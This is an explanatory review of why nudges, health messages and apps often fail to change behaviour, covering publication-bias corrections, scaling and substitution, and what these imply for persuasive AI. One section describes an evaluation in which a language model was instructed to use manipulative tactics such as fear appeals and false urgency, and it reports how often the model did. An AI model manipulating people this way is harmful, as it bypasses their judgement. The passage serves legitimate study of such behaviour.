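# Why behaviour-change interventions fail, and what that implies for persuasive AI

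## What is a behaviour-change intervention, and what counts as failure?

A behaviour-change intervention is a planned attempt to change what people do without force, through a message, an app, a conversation or a change to the setting in which they choose. Tax offices use such interventions to get returns in on time, charities to raise money, and health services to get people to exercise or stop smoking. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) defines the term more widely, as "coordinated sets of activities designed to change specified behaviour patterns", which also covers penalties. In its model, a person needs three things to act: capability, opportunity (everything outside the person that makes the act possible or prompts it) and motivation (which includes habit and emotion as well as deliberate choice). A leaflet on the benefits of cycling may motivate someone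 who still lacks the opportunity because there is no cycle lane.

Most of the evidence comes from three families of intervention: nudges, health messages and digital apps. A nudge changes how options appear to steer choice without banning any of them or altering prices much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book popularised the term, add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid (quoted in Congiu and Moscati, 2022, *A Review of Nudges*). A canteen can nudge people towards fruit by putting it at eye level, but taking crisps off the menu doesn't count because it removes an option. Many nudges work through a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as an office thermostat's starting temperature each day. Health messages give people information or a reason, as a calorie count on a menu does. Digital apps stay with their users for longer. For example, a phone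 app may count steps, set a target and send an evening reminder to anyone who has fallen short.

Persuasive AI is a newer kind of intervention, in which a language model (a system that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini) argues or coaches in conversation. Somebody who doubts a vaccine can type out the doubt and get a reply to it, whereas every reader of a leaflet gets the same text.

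### What a study can measure

Interventions aim to change what people do, but researchers often measure beliefs, attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change. A belief is what a person takes to be true, an attitude is what they favour, and an intention is what they plan to do. The action itself comes after these, and it becomes a lasting habit if it continues without further prompting. Acting on a statement usually takes time or money, which merely agreeing with it does not.

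Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured everything on that list except habit. They tried 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text instead. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and decided whether to share a fact about food emissions on social media. They could then do a dull task, searching screens of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. For each page a participant completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

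The best intervention for belief raised it by 2.3 points, the best for policy support by 2.6, and the best for sharing by 12.1. None of the 11 interventions raised the number of pages completed. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but the letter-writers earned fewer trees than the people who read the literary passage.

Part of this is probably an artefact. The interventions that lowered tree planting also took the longest, and survey participants have limited patience. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five of the other interventions appeared to raise planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Also, 53% of the comparison group completed all eight pages, so more than half of the participants had little room to improve. Still, a team that had measured only policy support would have called the letter a success.

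### Reading the numbers

Sharing was a yes-or-no choice, so the 12.1 is a difference between two percentages, measured in percentage points (pp). About 12 more people in every 100 agreed to share. A rise from 40% to 44% is 4 pp, but it is also a 10% relative increase. Policy support was a rating, so the gain of 2.6 points is a difference in average rating, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 2.6 points, or one person in ten by 26.

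Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare results using Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and an intervention raises the average by 5, d is 0.2, which by convention counts as small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who got the intervention would score above the average person who did not, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

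Comparing people who got an intervention with people who didn't is not very informative unless the two groups were alike to begin with. A randomized trial makes this likely by using chance to decide who gets the intervention. Suppose 1,000 smokers want to quit and a coin toss gives half of them an app. If 60 of the 500 with the app quit (12%) and 45 of the 500 without it quit (9%), the app's effect is 3 percentage points, although its maker would see a 12% quit rate if it looked only at users.

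The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group gets. An active control group receives a plausible alternative instead of nothing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, gave its control group static cards that favoured one side, as the model did in conversation. For example, if people who see nothing stay at an average rating of 50, card readers reach 56, and people who talk with the model reach 59, the effect of the conversation is 9 points compared with nothing and 3 points compared with the cards. The first figure is relevant to whether AI persuasion works at all, and the second to how much it adds to a leaflet. In the study, the cards about health supplements, which were presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually convincing, and that may be one reason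 the model did worst on health.

### Six ways to fail

An intervention can fail because it never had an effect, or because its effect shrinks outside the study or fades over time. It can also fail because people agree with it but do not act, push back against it, or stop using it.

Asking people to sign a form at the top is an intervention whose reported effect, as far as anyone can now tell, never existed. In 2012 a team of five reported that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign the declaration of truth before the questions rather than after. In the first experiment, with 101 students in three groups, signing first cut cheating by about a standard deviation (d = −1.05). Other researchers cited the paper 345 times, and governments spent time and effort putting the idea into practice. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans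 and colleagues, 2020) then reported a repeat of the experiment with 1,235 people, run by a group that included all five original researchers. This time there was almost no effect (d = −0.04).

The 2012 paper also included a field experiment on 13,488 car-insurance customers. Kristal and colleagues re-examined it and found that the two groups' odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, a gap that random assignment would almost never produce with so many people. *Clusterfake*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, states that the field experiment contains fabricated data.

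Publication bias, the tendency for positive or statistically significant results to be published more often than others, can create or inflate an apparent effect without any fraud or error. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* cites an earlier count in which 20.5% of social-science studies with null findings were published, against 61.5% of those with strong positive findings. If 100 studies found a gain of 10 points and another 100 found no gain, the true average would be 5. At those publication rates, about 62 of the first group and 21 of the second would be published, and the published average would be 7.5. How widely this bias applies is disputed. The same article found no such pattern in its own sample of 527 Swedish articles, while *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys that found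 worse bias in some social sciences than in biomedicine.

An effect can also be real and still shrink. *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* (Bryan, Tipton and Yeager, 2021) describes the case of Opower, a company that shows households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. Across 17 field experiments and roughly 600,000 households, the comparison cut energy use by 2%. In the next 8 million households, the average cut was much smaller. This was because the first communities to sign up were richer and greener than the later ones, with bigger houses and heated pools to turn down, and not because anyone had made a statistical mistake. Variation in effect between studies, beyond what chance would produce, is called heterogeneity. If a letter cuts energy use by 3% in wealthy towns and by 0.5% elsewhere, the average depends on which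 towns the company tries.

Small differences in delivery can change an intervention's effect as much as differences between people. Bryan and colleagues describe a trial in which a tax-preparation firm used parents' tax data to fill in their college-aid forms, and enrolment rose by 8 percentage points. In a later trial, parents only learned that they could use their tax data this way and where to get help, which had no detectable effect. Effects also vary by country. Messages about what other people do have changed behaviour in American samples, but *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports that, across countries, none of three such messages raised belief in climate change, and the only one to affect tree planting reduced it.

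Psychologists use the term intention–behaviour gap for cases where people's intentions change but their actions do not. The letter-writers in the climate tournament came close to showing this gap. *Learning from Behavioural Changes That Fail* (Osman, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) sorts 65 studies into eight causal patterns of failure and includes several variations of the gap. Information can make people pick healthier food in a simulated supermarket without changing their body mass index. Calorie labels can lead diners to choose a lower-calorie main course, which they then make up for with higher-calorie side dishes and drinks. People may also be willing to act but lack the opportunity. Croatia made organ donation the default in the 1980s, but this had little effect for years because the country lacked the medical infrastructure for transplants. Osman and colleagues conclude that failure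 is surprisingly common. Their collection is good evidence of how interventions fail, but it can't establish how often, because they searched for articles that used words such as "backfire" and "rebound".

Reactance is the motive to resist when people feel their freedom to choose is under threat. *Nudges that fail*, a 2017 article by Sunstein, takes it to be rare for nudges. According to *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy*, people experiencing reactance may even regain a sense of control by picking an option that is objectively worse for them. Reactance is only one possible cause of a backfire. For example, Osman and colleagues report anti-soda advertisements that raised the consumption of sugary drinks. Viewers may have resented the lecture, or the advertisements may have reminded them of sugary drinks.

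The last two failures take time to appear. User retention is the share of people who still use a service after a given period. If an app adds 1,000 steps a day for anyone who opens it, but only 5 in 100 users still open it after a year, the average gain across all 100 is 50 steps a day. Similarly, a charity's reminders can bring in donations now but cause many people to leave its mailing list later.

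Effects also fade in people who never dropped out. This is called effect decay, and the persistence share measures how much of the original effect remains. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points on the day and 4 of those points remain a month later, the persistence share is 40%. A study that ends when the participant closes the browser cannot detect this decay.

### Persuasion and manipulation

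Worry about persuasive AI is mostly about manipulation, but definitions of manipulation differ. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or a behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping but not equivalent. Both draw nearly the same distinction in substance: rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that a person can weigh and reject, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. For example, a model promoting a risky fund to a saver could persuade rationally by setting out the fund's past returns and losses, or manipulate by falsely claiming that the offer closes tonight. Real cases are often less clear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate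 influence among the open difficulties.

This gives researchers two things to measure. Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and persuasive efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with it, whatever tactics it used. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They gave the other only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% from the model with the goal alone. On this topic, both versions changed people's beliefs or actions more than the cards used for comparison on most measures, with no detectable difference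 between the two versions. The manipulative instructions did make some difference on finance and health. Across conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but this is only a correlation, and a model may use guilt more when someone is already resisting.

So evidence on persuasion bears only partly on manipulation. A large shift in opinion may come from good arguments, which is no cause for alarm. A model that shifts no opinions may still have done wrong, because trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even when it fails. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They may not set out to seriously harm participants, so they ask them to give part of a small bonus to an invented non-profit or to choose between invented supplements, and the cases people fear most go untested in the laboratory. Older research on health campaigns and step counters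 mostly covers open attempts to influence people. People have to notice a campaign to resist it, so a covert attempt might avoid the resistance that makes an open one fail.

### Limits of people and limits of tools

Nudges, campaigns and apps could do little to adapt to individuals. Opower's comparison of households' energy use worked on a household with a heated pool, but was less useful to one with an old refrigerator and no money to replace it. A conversational model could be used to find out which situation a household was in, but it could not pay for a new refrigerator.

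The six failures raise the question of which come from human nature and which from the weakness of the old tools. Forgetting, tiredness and settled habit seem to be facts about people, and would limit an AI as they limited a poster. A reminder that arrives at the wrong moment seems to be a fault in the tool. Phantom effects come from the way researchers work, so studies of AI persuasion can have them too. The other failures are hard to classify without testing. The direct test is to use a conversational model where a leaflet or an app failed, measure the same outcome against the same control group, and see whether the failure recurs. If it does not, the old tool was at fault, but if it does, the reason may be either human nature or a model that is not yet good enough.

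## Do nudges work once publication bias is removed?

To claim that AI persuades better than older tools, we need to know how well those tools worked. For nudges, the best-known figure comes from a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021). It pools the results of randomized experiments that tested a single nudging technique on individuals and measured a real or hypothetical choice. The corrected version of the paper covers 447 effects from 212 publications and gives an average effect of d = 0.43. At that size, about 67% of nudged people would score above the average person in the comparison group.

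The first version of the meta-analysis had 455 effects and an average effect size of 0.45. According to *How effective is nudging? #3*, a post on erikgahner.dk, the team then updated 50 effect sizes and dropped a few that came from a retracted study. The conclusions stayed the same. Nudges that rearranged the options, such as defaults, worked better than nudges that gave information or helped people do what they already intended, and nudges changed food choices more than any other behaviour.

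Mertens and colleagues also found that small studies tended to report larger effects than large ones, a common sign of publication bias. Adjusting for severe bias would lower the average effect in the corrected data to 0.08. They thought the evidence for bias that severe was only partial, and kept 0.43 as their headline estimate. In July 2022 the same journal published three letters from researchers who had reanalysed the data and disagreed.

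### How to correct for missing studies

Researchers can't count unpublished results, so they infer them from the pattern of published ones. One way is to compare small studies with large ones. A study's standard error is how far chance typically moves its result from the true effect. For d in an experiment with two equal groups, it is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants, which gives 0.2 for 100 people and 0.02 for 10,000. A result is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.39 in the small study and 0.04 in the large one.

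Now suppose a nudge does nothing, many teams test it, and journals print only the significant successes. A few studies of each size will pass the threshold by luck. Readers will then see small studies with effects of 0.4 or more and large studies with effects of about 0.05. A researcher can fit a straight line through these results:

reported effect = a + b × standard error

Egger's test, a standard check for bias, tests whether the slope b differs from zero. The precision-effect test (PET) uses the intercept a as the corrected average, because a is the effect expected in a study so large that chance played no part. But small studies may have larger effects because their nudges are stronger. A team can rearrange one canteen with great care, but a team studying 10,000 households will probably just send letters. The fitted line doesn't show whether the larger effects in small studies come from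 stronger nudges or from missing studies.

Selection models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. Suppose journals have published 60 significant results, which average 0.5, and 20 non-significant ones, which average 0.1. The published average is 0.40. If the modeller's assumptions imply that 60 significant results should come with 80 non-significant ones, then three-quarters of the non-significant results are missing. Counting each of the 20 four times lowers the average to 0.27. The figure of 80 depends on the assumed distribution of true effects, usually a bell curve, and much of the later argument is about that assumption.

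In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches. Their method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, fits many models and gives the most weight to those that predicted the data best. They noted that the slope b in the nudge data was 2.10, which is severe by a published rule of thumb. At that slope, an experiment with 100 people would typically report an effect 0.38 larger than one with 10,000.

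After correcting for publication bias, Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.04 in Cohen's d, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Some studies had contributed several results, which the method could not handle properly, so they also ran it with only the most precise result from each study and got 0.11. The table shows their averages on the same scale.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result per study |
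|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (e.g. nutrition labels) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (e.g. defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (e.g. reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For all nudges together, "no average effect" and "some average effect" predicted the data about equally well, so the evidence was inconclusive. When only the most precise results were included, the evidence favoured some average effect by about 3 to 1. For information nudges, the full data favoured no average effect by 34 to 1.

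Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data. A selection model gave an average effect of −0.01. Averaging only the studies with enough participants to detect a plausible effect gave 0.07, and adding mirror images of the results that made the data lopsided gave 0.08. They put more emphasis on how much the effects varied. The original team estimated that, if bias was severe, the average effect would be 0.08 and 95% of true effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08, from strongly harmful to strongly beneficial.

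The third letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022), examined the distribution of effect sizes. In finance, food and two other domains, the effects stop abruptly at or just below zero, as they would if researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. A few very large effects raise the average to 0.43, so 63% of all effects fall below it.

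### Does an average of unlike studies mean anything?

*Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022), rejects both the original average and the corrected ones. It examines the studies with the largest and smallest effects among food nudges and among reminders. The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a university cafeteria where people ate more pasta on days when the portions served were 50% larger. The smallest, d = −0.24, came from an online study in which fewer people chose a vegetarian dish from an imaginary restaurant's menu when these dishes had their own section. The average of the two, d = 1.42, does not describe the effect of either intervention.

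Even the negative sign on the menu study's effect was debatable, because the researchers had expected a separate section to put people off. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the pasta study, told the bloggers that the study contained no nudge.

The largest reminder effect was also unreliable. It came from a trial of bedtime text reminders with 46 teenagers, which found no overall effect on sleep. Among the 20 white, non-Hispanic participants, however, the effect was d = 1.18, and Mertens and colleagues included only this result in their meta-analysis. They had asked for the figures on the other participants but got no reply. Including only this subgroup introduced a selection bias that the original paper did not have.

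Joe and colleagues object that the average combines effects that aren't comparable, like averaging 2 storeys with 2 metres. Variation alone wouldn't make an average meaningless, since a family's average height still means something even though its members differ in height. They also found the corrected figures hard to believe. Maier and colleagues had estimated that financial nudges have an average effect of zero and do not vary, which would mean that neither choosing someone's default car insurance nor reminding a borrower of an honour code has any effect. Joe and colleagues thought it more likely that the corrections don't work. They added that bias can also make nudges look less effective than they are, because researchers may not bother to test a nudge whose effect is obvious.

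Maier and colleagues conceded part of this in the *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that it is good practice not to pool such different nudges, and said they had pooled them only because the original team had. With hindsight, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. They also noted that finding no evidence of an effect is different from finding evidence that there is none.

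But they defended the average as a guide to what to expect. An official who hears that bedtime texts had an effect of 1.18 on 20 teenagers should expect much less, because a result from so few people could be luck. Combining that result with the record of reminders and similar nudges lowers the estimate to 0.07. They also calculated that, after correction, only 21.5% of the nudges in the academic literature have effects above 0.3.

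The official should certainly expect less than 1.18, but how much less depends on which other studies count as comparable, which is the question the bloggers originally raised.

### When real effects cancel out

Suppose a health service posts people a letter with a ready-made appointment for a screening test. In one town, attendance rises from 40% to 50% because nobody has to phone. In another, it falls from 60% to 50% because the times don't suit people and they never rebook. The average effect is zero, even though the letter changed attendance by 10 percentage points in both towns. If only the first trial is published, a perfect correction for publication bias will rightly lower the average from 10 points to zero, but the service couldn't tell from that average that it should keep the letter in the first town and drop it in the second.

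This kind of harm does happen. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a colonoscopy study in which attendance was 22% lower among people who received a fixed appointment by post than among those who had to book their own.

The corrected average depends heavily on how common such harm is. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack discussed this in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a post on the blog Replication Index. In the nudge data, 91% of the reported effects are positive. Yet a bell curve with the average of 0.04 and spread of 0.32 that Maier and colleagues estimated would put about 45% of true effects below zero. Both can be right only if a great many harmful results went unpublished.

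Schimmack suggests instead that most nudges do very little, some do a lot and hardly any do harm. Published results would look much the same under either reading, with many small positive effects, few negative ones and a long tail of large ones, so they cannot show which is right. On Schimmack's reading, the near-zero average comes largely from assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their centre.

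This is a serious objection to the selection models. It has less force against the 0.07 that Szaszi and colleagues got by averaging only the larger studies, since that method doesn't fill in any harmful results. (It does favour whatever kind of nudge is easy to test on thousands of people.)

Schimmack goes further and averages only the true effects above zero. This gives 0.44 and 0.26 in the critics' own models, and Schimmack concludes that the critics never showed the positive effects to be inflated. But this average would be positive even if the mean effect were zero. The upper half of a bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.3 gives an average of 0.24. People choosing a nudge also don't know in advance that its effect will be positive.

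Schimmack's own method, z-curve, doesn't assume a bell curve and uses only positive results. It estimates their average effect at 0.37 after correction, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It also predicts that about 72% of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repeat. This is decent evidence that many published nudges worked where researchers tried them. The estimate of how much is missing from the record is imprecise. Z-curve estimates that 46% of the positive results would be significant if journals had published everything, compared with the 66% in print, but the interval runs from 17% to 73%, which is consistent with both heavy selection and no selection.

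### A narrower test on climate behaviour

An average should be easier to interpret when the pooled studies are more alike. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies, most of them randomized. The interventions all aimed to get households or individuals to behave in greener ways without paying them. The uncorrected average effect was 0.093, with positive values meaning greener behaviour. Correcting for publication bias with the Bayesian method Maier and colleagues used reduced it to 0.000, and the data favoured a zero average by 63.5 to 1.

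Large benefits and large harms are very unlikely to be cancelling out, because the model estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at only 0.04. The result could still depend on the choice of correction. Nearly all the weight in the analysis went to PET, which fits a straight line through the results of small and large studies. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the average effect was 0.064 and the evidence for and against an effect was close to even.

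The conclusion can depend on the method used to correct for publication bias. For the 38 estimates labelled "engagement", the full method favoured a zero average by about 10 to 1, while selection models alone favoured a real effect by about 34 to 1. Small studies in this field clearly report larger effects. If this is because results are missing, the average is probably zero, but if small teams delivered stronger interventions, the PET adjustment has removed a real effect.

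Larger studies would help, but they would have to be very large. The climate studies with more than 500 people per group had an uncorrected average effect of 0.028, and Hardaker and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of that size takes at least 40,100 participants. Only eight of the 17 estimates from those studies were based on that many. The overall results mostly concern interventions other than nudges in the narrow sense, which account for only 11 of the 144 estimates. Those 11 still averaged 0.169 after correction for publication bias, but the evidence was again inconclusive.

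Two other reviews point to small average effects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies that tried to improve people's health by telling them how others behave. The small average gain disappeared after correction for publication bias, with moderate evidence that the true effect was zero. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses in health, finance and sustainability. Correction reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063, but the interval (0.044 to 0.08) excluded zero. The data include financial incentives, so this is not an estimate for nudges alone.

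### Fabricated data

All of these corrections assume that the published data are genuine, but that isn't always true. A 2012 paper on signing forms at the top has since been retracted. Its laboratory result did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiment, and according to Data Colada, its field experiment on car-insurance customers contained fabricated data.

Correcting for publication bias would have done little to protect against the fabrication, and might have made matters worse. The field experiment reported on 13,488 customers, which implies a standard error of about 0.017 if each customer counts once. Methods that give larger studies more weight would have favoured it over almost any honest laboratory experiment. Selection models would not have detected it either, because they estimate which results went unpublished, and this one was published. Repeating a study with new participants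 is a better safeguard, since a false effect should fail to reappear whether it came from luck, selective reporting or fabrication.

Mertens and colleagues excluded the retracted papers of a Cornell University food laboratory with a record of misconduct, and checked that their results held without the laboratory's other papers. Nobody can exclude fraud that hasn't been detected, and Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review found no study that estimates how much fabrication inflates published effects.

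### What both sides can accept

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The original team has since acknowledged the publication bias, according to erikgahner.dk, and its critics accept that some nudges work. Hardly anyone now defends 0.43 as the effect size to expect from a new nudge.

Preregistered studies offer a check that needs no statistical correction, because researchers commit to a plan before they see the data and so have less room to search for a favourable result. Szaszi and colleagues' review cites a meta-analysis of such studies that found an average effect of 0.23, about half the original figure. Another check is to collect every trial an organisation ran, published or not. For government nudge units, this gave average effects well below the academic ones. Both checks give averages above zero, but the preregistered average could still be too high because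 some preregistered studies may also go unpublished.

Both sides also accept that effects vary widely and that nobody can yet predict them well. One clue is that people seem to respond more readily to a nudge when they already wanted the option it favours. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence for this, and evidence that telling people about the nudge makes no difference.

Defaults have the best record. In one meta-analysis that the 2025 review describes, 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found the reverse of what the researchers intended, so roughly four in five worked. One default tested on 11 groups of participants had a significant effect in 10, but the effect size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. After correction for publication bias, the average effects of information and reminders are close to zero. A conversational model that outperforms an information leaflet may therefore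 have outperformed something with almost no effect. Comparing the model with a well-chosen default would be a much harder test.

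## Why do effects shrink when interventions are used at scale?

Many governments have nudge units, teams that rewrite letters, forms and reminders and test the new versions on the public. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomized trials by two of the largest American units, covering 23 million people. One trial tested a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. On average, the nudges added 1.4 percentage points to the share of people who did what the agency wanted, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals.

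Publication bias can't have inflated the 1.4, because the units kept a record of every trial and handed over the results whether or not they were flattering. The 8.7 had no such protection. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. (Power is a trial's chance of detecting an effect that is really there.)

In a working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical journal trial tested each nudge on 484 people and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. The typical nudge-unit trial tested each nudge on 10,006 people and could detect an effect of 0.8 points. In the typical journal trial, a result has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If an editor accepted only significant results, a nudge that truly adds 1.4 points could therefore be published only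 if chance had at least tripled its measured effect.

Most of the gap between published effects and effects at scale exists because the published estimates were too high, not because the interventions work less well at scale. This fits the low average effects that remain after correction for publication bias.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the kind of nudge used. The academics more often dealt with people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Academic skill doesn't seem to matter much. Trials at the federal unit with university researchers directly involved had an average effect of 1.0 points, compared with 1.7 at the other unit, which had no academic involvement.

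The 1.4-point average is probably a low estimate of what such units could achieve. The units could rarely change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did. An agency that tests several letters can also keep the best one, and rewording a letter costs almost nothing. Still, when DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the units' average, the median guess was 4 points, though those who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95.

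### People who were nearly ready to act

Some effects do shrink, even when the first measurement was unbiased. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied two causes, using 123 nudge trials by academics and government agencies and two trials of text reminders for COVID-19 vaccination. The reminder trials covered 187,134 and 149,720 patients of UCLA Health, a California healthcare provider.

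The first cause is weak prior motivation. A reminder helps someone who wants a vaccine and keeps forgetting to book, but does little for someone who thinks the vaccine is dangerous. Saccardo and colleagues had no direct measure of motivation, so they used the share of the comparison group who acted without a nudge. Across the 123 trials, effects grew as this share rose to about 30%, and then tended to fall. Effects may be small when the share is very low because most people are unwilling, and they shrink when it is very high because few people are left to nudge.

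The vaccination trials showed the same pattern. The first reminder raised the vaccination rate at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. The second trial tested another reminder on patients who had neither booked an appointment nor received a dose eight days after the first, and it raised their vaccination rate by only 0.8 points. Patients who had recently had a flu vaccine responded more strongly than those who hadn't.

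This may explain why similar trials disagree. A large trial in Rhode Island found that text messages did not increase COVID-19 vaccination. Its participants were still unvaccinated one to two months after the vaccine had become available to every adult, and only 2% of the comparison group got a first dose during the study, compared with 31% in California. If a health service tested reminders on its keenest patients and then texted everyone else, the effect would fall sharply, even with the same text and the same analysis.

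Low uptake doesn't prove low motivation, since people may also lack transport or time off work. In a later revision, Saccardo and colleagues used the safer term low "propensity" instead. The pattern also appears in a 14-month experiment by Jana Eßer and colleagues, listed in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2026), which sent people repeated newsletters about eating less meat. The newsletters had no detectable average effect on how much meat people said they ate. People who already ate little meat, and so had the least to cut, reduced their intake moderately.

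One response is to give different people different messages. A 2026 study by Ilana Brody and colleagues, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, looked at targeting messages by people's past behaviour. For example, someone who completed last year's workplace training may need only a reminder. Someone who skipped it may need to hear why it matters, but motivating people is harder than reminding them.

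### Gains that came from somewhere else

The other cause is substitution. A nudge may change where or when people do something without making them do it more often. Researchers who measure only one place, or stop measuring early, will count that shift as a gain.

Suppose a clinic texts 1,000 patients about a flu vaccine and leaves another 1,000 alone. The local pharmacies also offer the vaccine.

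| People vaccinated | Texted | Not texted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the clinic, within one month | 130 | 100 | +30 |
| At pharmacies, within one month | 180 | 200 | −20 |
| Anywhere, within one month | 310 | 300 | +10 |
| Anywhere, within two months | 392 | 390 | +2 |

The clinic's records show a gain of 3 percentage points, or 30 extra patients. But 20 of them would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy, so the real gain after a month is 1 point. In the second month the other group nearly catches up, because most of the remaining 10 would have got round to it anyway. The final gain is 0.2 points, a fifteenth of the gain the clinic recorded.

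The Californian results were similar. Saccardo and colleagues could check the state's vaccination register as well as UCLA Health's records. Within four weeks, the first reminder had raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 points, but vaccinations anywhere in California by only 1.0. After eight weeks, the gain at UCLA Health was still 2.8 points, while the statewide gain had fallen to 0.5 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The reminder still did some good, since an earlier dose helps in a pandemic. It also brought patients to UCLA Health, which a hospital may value. But for a government that wanted more people vaccinated, the benefit was much smaller than the gain in the hospital's records.

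Across the 123 trials, reported effects were about 4 points larger when the outcome measure could miss other ways of doing the same thing than when it covered them all. They were about 7 points larger in studies that stopped within a week than in longer ones. These are only correlations, because the trials differed in other ways too, but in the vaccination trials the same intervention had a smaller measured effect when the outcome measure was broader.

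Academic trials more often used narrow measures, and their participants were more likely to act without prompting. In this set of trials, the academic effects were 5.7 points larger than the government ones, and adjusting for these differences reduced the gap to 3.0. That reduction can't simply be added to the 70% that DellaVigna and Linos attribute to selective publication, because the two analyses used different sets of trials and the same study can have a small sample, a large effect by chance and a narrow measure. Baseline uptake and the choice of measure still mattered after Saccardo and colleagues allowed for publication bias.

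Experiments on AI persuasion can have the same flaw. If a chatbot persuades people to give £5 to one charity and they then give £5 less to another, a study that counts only the first donation will report a gain even though the total given to charity hasn't changed.

### After the programme ends

Measuring for longer can also show an effect fading. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a megastudy of gym attendance. A megastudy is an experiment that tests many interventions at once on one large sample with one outcome. The 61,293 participants were members of an American gym chain who had signed up for a programme to build an exercise habit. Fifty-three groups each received a different four-week programme, and one more group served as a comparison. According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, every programme included workout planning, reminders and tiny rewards in Amazon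 points, and most added something else.

During the four weeks, 24 of the 53 programmes (45%) detectably raised attendance. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, gives the gains as between 0.14 and 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of the comparison group's 1.48. The most effective programme paid people for coming back after a missed workout. The researchers then followed attendance for another ten weeks. Only 8% of the programmes had an effect they could still measure after the four weeks, according to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*

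The fall from 45% to 8% overstates how much the effects faded. Most programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants, and Collins calculates that with about that many, only a gain of about 0.32 visits or more could be reliably detected. A programme that added 0.3 visits during the four weeks and 0.15 afterwards would have kept half its effect, but the remaining effect would probably have gone undetected. But these were gym members who had volunteered to exercise more, so they already had the motivation that reminders seem to depend on. If a month of prompts and payments seldom gave them a clear habit, it's hard to see why it would work better on people who had never joined a gym.

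Duckworth and Milkman (2022), two of the megastudy's organisers, warn in *A guide to megastudies* that the best result in such a study is likely to be an overestimate, because the winning programme was probably lucky as well as good. They recommend adjusting its effect downwards before using it. As a rough illustration, suppose all 53 programmes truly added 0.2 visits a week. With groups of about 1,000, chance alone would typically make the best one appear to add a little over 0.4, so a gym chain that adopted it would get about half the increase measured in the experiment.

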